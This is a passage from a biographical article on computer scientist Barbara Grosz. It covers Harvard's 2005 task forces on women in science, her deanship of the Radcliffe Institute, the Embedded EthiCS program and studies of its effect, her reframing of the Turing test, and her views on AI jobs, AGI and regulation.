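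A few hours later, at the same conference, Harvard's president, Lawrence Summers, suggested that differences in "intrinsic aptitude" might help explain why so few women held top positions in science. The remarks made national headlines. Harvard professors were already arguing that year about a fall in tenure offers to women. Harvard Magazine's *Tenure Task Forces* reported that on February 3 Summers announced two task forces in response to the controversy. The historian of science Evelynn Hammonds chaired the one on women faculty, and Grosz chaired the one on women in science and engineering. Drew Faust, then dean of the Radcliffe Institute, coordinated both task forces.

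Both groups reported on May 16. Grosz's task force found that women's share of the sciences fell from 42% of undergraduates to 20% of postdoctoral researchers, according to Harvard Magazine's *Engineering Equity*. It therefore made proposals for each stage of a career:

| Stage | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Undergraduates | Study centers for introductory science courses; a summer research program with housing on campus |
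| Doctoral students and postdocs | Closer mentoring; paid maternity leave; more child care scholarships |
| Postdocs and junior faculty | "Research-enabling" grants, so that people caring for children or other relatives could hire help or buy equipment |
| Any career transition | Grants to help scientists reach the next stage or return after a break |
| Search committees and department chairs | Training on bias and on how to run a fair search |

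The study centers would be open to everyone, which would help with the problem the student had described with study groups. Hammonds's group proposed a senior vice provost to oversee faculty appointments and publish data on them. The new post was meant to prevent a repeat of what had happened after 1991 by making someone responsible for remembering.

Harvard adopted part of the package at once. In their official response, *Statement on reports of Task Forces on Women Faculty*, Summers and Hyman promised to start searching for the vice provost, prepare leadership training for the deans, plan the study centers and summer program, and survey junior faculty. They committed $50 million over ten years and left the other proposals for further study. Faust called the first $5 million a year "earnest money", and William Kirby, by then the dean of the faculty, pointed out that hiring several scientists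 could use up the fund quickly.

Within the next two years, Hammonds became the vice provost, and in 2006 Harvard opened an office for postdoctoral researchers. Modjaz (2007) reported in *Discussion* that by July 2007 Harvard was piloting the research-enabling grants and a fund for dependent care during professional travel. New parents on the faculty could have a semester free of teaching and an extra year before their tenure decision for each child.

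Grosz gave her own assessment that October, in a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Reform, vigilance needed to boost women in science* (2007). She praised these changes but presented figures that were still discouraging:

| Women as a share of | Life sciences | Physical sciences |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 57% | 33% |
| Doctoral students | 45% | 39% |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 37% | 16% |
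| Assistant and associate professors | 31% | 32% |
| Full professors | 13% | 7% |

"They're here, we're just losing them," Grosz said. The table supports her better in the life sciences than in the physical sciences, where the share of women rises twice from one career stage to the next. It also doesn't follow one group of people through their careers. Harvard had hired many of its full professors much earlier, when fewer women earned doctorates, and Grosz's 2005 calculation shows how slowly the bottom row can change. But slow turnover can't explain why women made up 57% of undergraduates in the life sciences and only 37% of postdocs, because few people stay in either position for long.

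Grosz wanted universities to change the academic career path as well as help women fit the existing one. When Harvard was about to expand its science faculty, she argued that it should "lead in the redesign of the professoriate". She had also served on the National Academies committee that produced *Beyond Bias and Barriers*, a study of women in academic science and engineering. The committee blamed "unintentional biases and outmoded institutional structures" for holding women back and rejected lack of talent as the cause.

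### Radcliffe

The Radcliffe Institute for Advanced Study grew out of Radcliffe College, a women's college that formally merged with Harvard in 1999. It gives scholars, scientists and artists one-year fellowships to pursue their own projects, and it houses the Schlesinger Library, a major collection on the history of women in America. Grosz became its first dean of science in 2001.

A residential year suits a historian better than a biologist, who can't easily leave a laboratory for that long. Harvard Magazine's *Radcliffe Institute Dean Appointed* (2008) describes how Grosz arranged for laboratory scientists to come for part of the year, travel home when they needed to, or work with colleagues at Harvard. She also brought in clusters of fellows from related fields, because scientists tend to work in groups. The clusters also helped recruit women, and one in astrophysics had five women and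 two men.

Every September she assured the nonscientists that they would be able to follow the scientists' talks. She also asked all the fellows to explain what they meant by words such as "model", "theory" and "representation", which mean different things in different fields. One humanist later said they realized "how wonderful a jargon-free year was" only after attending a conference in their own field.

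When Faust became president of Harvard in July 2007, Grosz replaced her at Radcliffe as interim dean, and Faust made the appointment permanent in April 2008. Grosz's main creation as dean was Academic Ventures, a program of conferences, workshops and seminars led by six professors from several Harvard schools. It gave people who weren't fellows a reason to come to Radcliffe. Its subjects included cybersecurity, a national digital library and women's leadership in global health. A 2010 conference called "Why Books?" brought together academics, librarians and students. The institute also began digitizing the Schlesinger Library's collections and moved the fellows into a renovated building, Byerly Hall.

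She did much of this during a financial crisis. The institute had already cut staff in 2003, when its managers feared a shortfall of up to $50 million over twelve years. The 2008 crash then shrank Harvard's endowment. Harvard Magazine reported that the endowment supplied 87% of Radcliffe's revenue in fiscal 2009, compared with 38% for the university as a whole. Harvard expected to cut endowment payments by 8% the next year and probably by another 12% the year after. If Radcliffe's payments fell at the same rate, it would lose about a sixth of its income in two years. The institute appointed fewer fellows for two years before raising the number to 51 for 2011–12, according to Harvard Magazine's *Roundup of recent Harvard news* (2011).

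Grosz announced in April 2011 that she would step down as dean that summer. According to an institute spokesperson cited in Hu's *Grosz To Step Down as Dean*, she had originally planned to stay for five years, not ten, and could not do research at the level she wanted while she was dean. In her letter to colleagues, Grosz wrote that she was "hungry for the intense scholarly life we afford our fellows". She spent the next year as a fellow at Stanford's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, then went back to teaching and research at Harvard. Her work on care teams for children with complex conditions followed. The historian Lizabeth Cohen took over as interim dean.

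### Honors

| Year | Honor | What it recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 2003–14 | Election to the American Philosophical Society (2003), American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2004), National Academy of Engineering (2008) and Royal Society of Edinburgh (corresponding fellow, 2014) | Her standing as a scholar and engineer |
| 2007 | Influential Paper Award, International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems | The 1996 paper with Sarit Kraus that extended SharedPlans to larger groups |
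| 2009 | Allen Newell Award, from AAAI and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | Research on language and multi-agent systems, leadership in AI, and building interdisciplinary institutions |
| 2015 | IJCAI Award for Research Excellence | Research on language, and theories and applications of collaboration among agents |
| 2017 | ACL Lifetime Achievement Award | Sustained contributions to computational linguistics |

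Grosz dates the Newell Award to 2009 in her curriculum vitae. Some lists date it to 2008, probably because ACM usually labels an award with the year before the ceremony.

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes the IJCAI award as AI's highest honor on its *Barbara J. Grosz* page. IJCAI gives it for consistently high-quality research over an entire career. All the winners before Grosz were men. The first was McCarthy, in 1985, and later ones included Marvin Minsky, Judea Pearl and Geoffrey Hinton. Aravind Joshi, who developed centering with Grosz, won in 1997, and Hector Levesque, co-author of the rival theory of teamwork, won in 2013.

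She also received service awards from AAAI in 1999 and IJCAI in 2001. The IJCAI award is named after Donald Walker, who led the speech group at SRI when Grosz joined it in 1973.

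## Ethics in computer science and her public views on AI

Grosz's work on ethics drew partly on SharedPlans, her theory of teamwork, which links intention to ability. In her 2018 essay, she derived a rule for dialogue systems from that link: an agent can't commit to an activity it knows it can't do. She wrote that every system should follow this rule but that few did.

In her mildest example, someone asks a phone assistant for the nearest gas station and gets a list of 16. When the person asks "Which ones are open?", the assistant offers to search the web for those words. More seriously, some assistants could find the nearest emergency room but not a place to get a sprained ankle treated. One that her students tested responded with web pages on how to treat a sprain. A person who can answer one of those questions can answer the other, so users expect the same of a machine. In *Architects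 of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Grosz told Ford (2018) that the same mistake could be fatal if the question were about a heart attack.

Taken literally, her rule wouldn't have prevented this, because the assistant had no information about its own limits. Designers therefore have to find out what a system can't do before they release it, and be honest with users about those limits.

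Grosz ended the essay by arguing that ethics, like collaboration, has to be part of a system's design from the start. The comparison is a little loose, because some ethical faults are easy to repair. A company could probably fix the answer about sprained ankles quickly. Her point is stronger for faults in a system's data. She told Ford that until a few years earlier, medical researchers had studied only males, even among mice. A program that reads all the resulting papers will draw limited conclusions, and its designers can't add the missing studies afterward.

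### The ethics course

In 2015 Grosz designed a Harvard course called "Intelligent Systems: Design and Ethical Challenges", which she taught with colleagues from the philosophy department. For the first assignment, students tested the assistants on their phones. They also examined toys that could supposedly hold a conversation, and Grosz described some of the errors they found as potentially life-threatening. By the second year, 140 people were competing for 30 places, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Embedding ethics in computer science curriculum* (2019).

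Students in the course pushed for more discussion of ethical reasoning. As The Harvard Crimson reported, one of them suggested that Grosz contact Alison Simmons, a philosophy professor. In 2017 the two founded Embedded EthiCS, a program that adds ethics lessons to existing computer science courses.

Grosz and her colleagues explained their reasons in *Embedded EthiCS*, a 2019 article in *Communications of the ACM*. They had noticed that even students who cared about ethics quickly forgot it once they were absorbed in a technical design task, and a separate ethics course wouldn't necessarily change that. Simmons told the Gazette that such courses can also make ethics seem like something that comes after the "real" computer science work.

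There was also a practical reason. In *A Clarification on Embedded EthiCS*, a 2019 letter to the student newspaper, Grosz and Simmons said they would welcome more courses that fully combined the two subjects but did not have the faculty to teach them.

### Inside a module

A philosophy doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow designs each module with the course's professor. They look for an ethical problem that the course material naturally raises. A course on networks covered fake news and censorship, for example, and a robotics course covered the future of work. The philosopher chooses readings, leads one or two class meetings and sets an assignment.

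The philosopher spends 14 to 20 hours a week during the semester preparing and teaching three or four modules, while the professor typically spends about three hours on each. Grosz and her colleagues found that it was important for the professor to be in class and for the assignment to count toward the grade. Both showed students that the module was a core part of the course.

Kate Vredenburgh, then a philosophy doctoral student, created a module on discrimination for Finale Doshi-Velez's machine learning course. In class, students consider an algorithm that predicts which applicants will succeed in sales jobs at a major retailer. It recommends fewer African-American applicants than white ones, and students consider whether this is discrimination if the employer has a sound business reason for its procedure.

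The answer depends partly on what makes discrimination wrong. Under an "anti-classification" theory, discrimination is wrong because it treats people differently based on a category such as race. Under an "anti-subordination" theory, it is wrong because it keeps a disadvantaged group down, which a procedure can do without using race.

Students then learn some mathematical definitions of fairness and an "impossibility" result that Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published in 2016. When success rates differ between groups and predictions are imperfect, an algorithm can't satisfy several reasonable definitions at once. A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the problem:

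| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Applicants who would succeed in the job | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants the algorithm recommends | 50 | 20 |
| Recommended applicants who would succeed | 40 | 16 |
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of suitable applicants it recommends | 80% | 80% |
| Share of unsuitable applicants it recommends | 20% (10 of 50) | 5% (4 of 80) |

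The algorithm is fair by two standards, since its recommendations are equally reliable for both groups and it finds the same share of suitable people in each. But an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get a recommendation as one from group B. The designer can make that likelihood equal only by making one of the other two measures unequal. Better engineering can reduce the errors, but as long as some remain, someone has to decide which kind of fairness matters most.

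For the assignment, students imagine they are software engineers at the Department of Labor. They design a hiring algorithm that reduces disparity between groups while producing good outcomes in the labor market, and they defend their choices. Grosz acknowledged that this is hard for computer scientists, who are used to proving that an answer is correct.

### Growth

One doctoral student developed modules for all four courses in spring 2017. The next academic year, two students added ten courses and repeated three of the original four. By October 2020 about 2,750 students had enrolled in courses with a module, according to the Harvard Gazette (2020).

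Early on, Grosz and Simmons had to work hard to persuade computer science professors to make room for philosophy. The program's director, Matthew Kopec, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it’s possible. Ethically, it’s complicated* (2025) that, largely because of ChatGPT, professors now want more modules than the program can run. Staffing is still a constraint. Kopec told The Harvard Crimson (2023) that permanent faculty posts in computer science and philosophy would solve "a lot of problems".

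Harvard's very large introductory course, CS50, uses a lighter version, with short ethics explanations and questions in the regular problem sets. The program has also helped Stanford, the Technion in Israel, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln and the University of Toronto start similar efforts. In a single academic year, Toronto counted more than 8,000 enrollments in computer science courses that included its ethics material.

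### Do the modules work?

In the pilot's surveys, more than 80% of students in every course agreed that the ethics sessions were interesting. In all but two courses, more than 80% said they would like to learn more about ethics in future computer science classes. These figures show that students liked the modules, but give little evidence of whether the modules changed what students do.

Some students doubted that the Embedded EthiCS modules worked. *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* (Lattman, 2023), a student magazine article, describes a module in a programming course with nearly 200 students, of whom about 50 came. The lecturer analyzed the meaning of "responsible" and then asked what an engineer should do about a design that would foreseeably cause harm. Lattman wrote in the assigned essay that she would not choose that design, an answer that seemed obvious. She hadn't learned how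 to foresee the harm, or what to do if a manager insisted on the design.

One computer science student told Lattman that the program was "almost just performative", while others enjoyed it. Simmons replied that feedback had been extremely positive and that she expected repeated modules to have an effect, though measuring it would take time.

The best evidence on repeating ethics modules comes from Toronto. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) summarizes two studies there by Diane Horton and colleagues, who asked students about their interest in ethics and their confidence in handling ethical problems. Scores rose after a first module, a result the researchers reproduced. More modules in the same semester did not raise confidence further. Scores fell between semesters, but a new module restored them to their earlier level.

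This supports spreading modules across a degree, as Harvard does, but not the 2019 article's stronger hope that modules would have a "compounding effect", because later modules in these studies only restored what students had lost. *Do Embedded Ethics Modules Have Impact Beyond the Classroom?* (2024), by Horton, Liu and colleagues, looks for longer-lasting effects. The University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* reports that modules in only one or two courses inspired students to learn more about the subject. Kopec, Magnani and colleagues also found positive results at Northeastern University.

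Wanting to learn more about ethics is different from acting on it, so Abdalla and colleagues studied a decision with real consequences, the search for a first job. They surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, all from schools that taught AI ethics in some form. Most ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical and social issues. Many had applied to companies whose activities they objected to, explaining that they needed the money (one would "take an internship from Satan" to avoid homelessness) or that unethical workplaces were unavoidable.

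The survey had no comparison group without ethics teaching, so it can't show that the teaching failed, but it does show how much a short lesson has to compete with. Full courses don't clearly do better. In *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) found that people who had taken a dedicated computing ethics course scored higher on some measures of ethical reflection and agency, but also believed more strongly that technology alone can solve society's problems. These are correlations, so the course may not have caused either difference.

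Grosz and her colleagues anticipated the measurement problem in 2019, when they wrote that no single module would produce an ethically minded designer and that they needed to follow students for years, even into their careers. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) still lists as an open question whether students carry ethical reasoning into later technical courses.

### Advising the field

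From 2015 to 2018, Grosz was the first chair of the standing committee of AI100, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. AI100 periodically examines how AI affects the way people work, live and play. Its first report, in 2016, was about life in a typical North American city in 2030.

She later chaired the committee behind the National Academies' *Fostering Responsible Computing Research* (2022), which applied the idea of ethics from the start to research itself. Its eight recommendations covered everyone involved, from individual researchers to the publishers of their papers. The most concrete ones would change what researchers have to do to get money, publish and win promotion:

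- **Funders** should require researchers to weave ethical and social questions into the whole of a proposal, instead of giving them a separate section, and should find reviewers who can judge them.
- **Universities** should give computing researchers access to experts in ethics and social science, and should value work across disciplines when they decide on tenure.
- **Journals and conferences** should set standards for how papers treat possible harms, and should encourage researchers to report consequences they did not expect.

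The committee also concluded that governments need to regulate computing technologies, because companies' decisions and market incentives shape how people use them. It admitted there was little if any data on which responsible research practices work best, and called for continuing assessment.

Grosz briefed the National Science Foundation's computing advisers on the report. According to MINT Lab's *National Academies Report Published*, Margaret Martonosi, who headed the foundation's computing directorate, called the report "a great service to the nation". In January 2023 the Computing Community Consortium (2023) published a paper suggesting ways to put the recommendations into practice.

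### A new question for Turing

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which a computer tries to converse so well that a judge can't tell it from a person. At a 2012 event in Edinburgh for the centenary of Turing's birth, Grosz suggested what Turing might ask today. In *What Question Would Turing Pose Today?* (2012), she asked whether a computer could work on a team, over a long period and in changing conditions, in such a way that "people on the team will not notice it is ...".

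She had three main objections to Turing's original test. In the game, language has no purpose except winning, whereas people normally use it to get things done together. Computers had also changed since Turing's time, from machines used by one person at a time to parts of networks where many people and programs share tasks. And a system either passes the test or fails it, so researchers can't measure partial progress. A computer teammate could start with simple group activities and move on to harder ones.

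Grosz explained to Ford that people shouldn't keep wondering "Why did it do that?" when the computer makes a mistake no human would make. She did not mean that they should mistake it for a person. Her explanation states the test better than her original wording, because it penalizes baffling errors but allows unusual strengths. Taken literally, the original wording would fail a computer that reads a thousand pages in a minute, since it is noticeably not human, though it may still be an excellent teammate.

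### Jobs, general AI and regulation

Grosz wanted AI to complement people at work, especially in medicine and education. "It would be a terrible mistake to replace people," she said in a BASF interview, *Artificial intelligence will support people, not replace them*, when she was chair of AI100. She argued that a program can process large amounts of data, but that patients need a doctor who knows them in depth. A teacher can't watch 30 or 40 students working on computers, but software can notice who is struggling and alert the teacher.

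In 2018 she told Ford that customer service showed what happens when companies choose to replace workers. Companies first replaced knowledgeable staff with cheaper workers who followed a script, then replaced those workers with computers that could follow it. Both the jobs and the service got worse, she said. Ford objected that capitalism rewards cutting costs. Grosz agreed, but pointed out that Volvo had made safety a selling point. She hoped companies could do the same with systems that work well with people.

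Part of her case depends on the systems being inadequate, so that part weakens as they improve. Her argument about knowing a patient in depth may last longer but is harder to test. The Volvo comparison works best where customers choose the product, but people who call a company for help seldom choose its phone system.

She told Ford, "I don't think AGI is the right direction to go," referring to artificial general intelligence, or AI with the broad abilities of a person. She thought the focus on AGI was "ethically dangerous" because mass unemployment and "robots run amok" were very distant problems that distracted people from the harm existing systems were doing. She also named two obstacles to AGI: collecting enough varied data ethically and getting a system to move flexibly between subjects.

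Grosz did not dismiss existential risk entirely. She supported research on safe design and noted that someone could easily put something very bad on a drone. But she thought it too extreme to stop AI research until people knew how to avoid every such threat, since that would also stop its benefits. She saw "extraordinary danger" in AI weapons and recognized that it would be difficult to refuse to build them if an enemy did.

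Her argument about distraction relied heavily on timing. AI has become much more general since 2018, so it is harder to set aside questions about jobs and control as problems for the far future. She also argued that existing systems raise ethical problems that need attention, and that argument doesn't depend on how soon AGI arrives.

She favored regulation, but wanted good design to come first. If social scientists and ethicists helped design a system, she told Ford, regulators would need to handle only the problems that design couldn't solve. She told BASF that technologists, social scientists, cognitive scientists and lawyers should all take part when governments write the rules. In their 2019 letter, she and Simmons wrote that regulation alone can't keep up with technology.

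### How her criticism of dialogue systems has aged

In 2018 Grosz said that systems claiming to carry on a dialogue "essentially don't work" once people leave the script. That was a fair description of the assistants her students tested. She blamed deep learning as well as poor engineering. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, and she said it produced systems that couldn't reason about a speaker's purposes. Someone who says "The printer is broken", for example, wants help, not the reply "Thanks, fact recorded". She also said that deep learning had not yet proved useful for common-sense reasoning.

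In a late-2010s profile, Harvard Magazine reported that Grosz thought systems able to take part in everyday dialogue were probably decades away and might need a hybrid of neural networks and rules written by people. ChatGPT, released in 2022, did not use such rules. Chatbots built on deep learning now routinely handle the printer, gas station and sprained ankle examples.

She was more accurate about data, warning researchers that "Twitter is not a real dialogue" and that they would need examples of people really talking to each other. Developers did train chatbots partly on conversations that people had written or rated for that purpose.

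Her warning about users' expectations has held up best. People still assume that a system that answers one question well can answer the next. Older assistants usually failed by returning an irrelevant list of web pages, so users could see the problem. Users may not notice when a modern chatbot is wrong, because it can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one.
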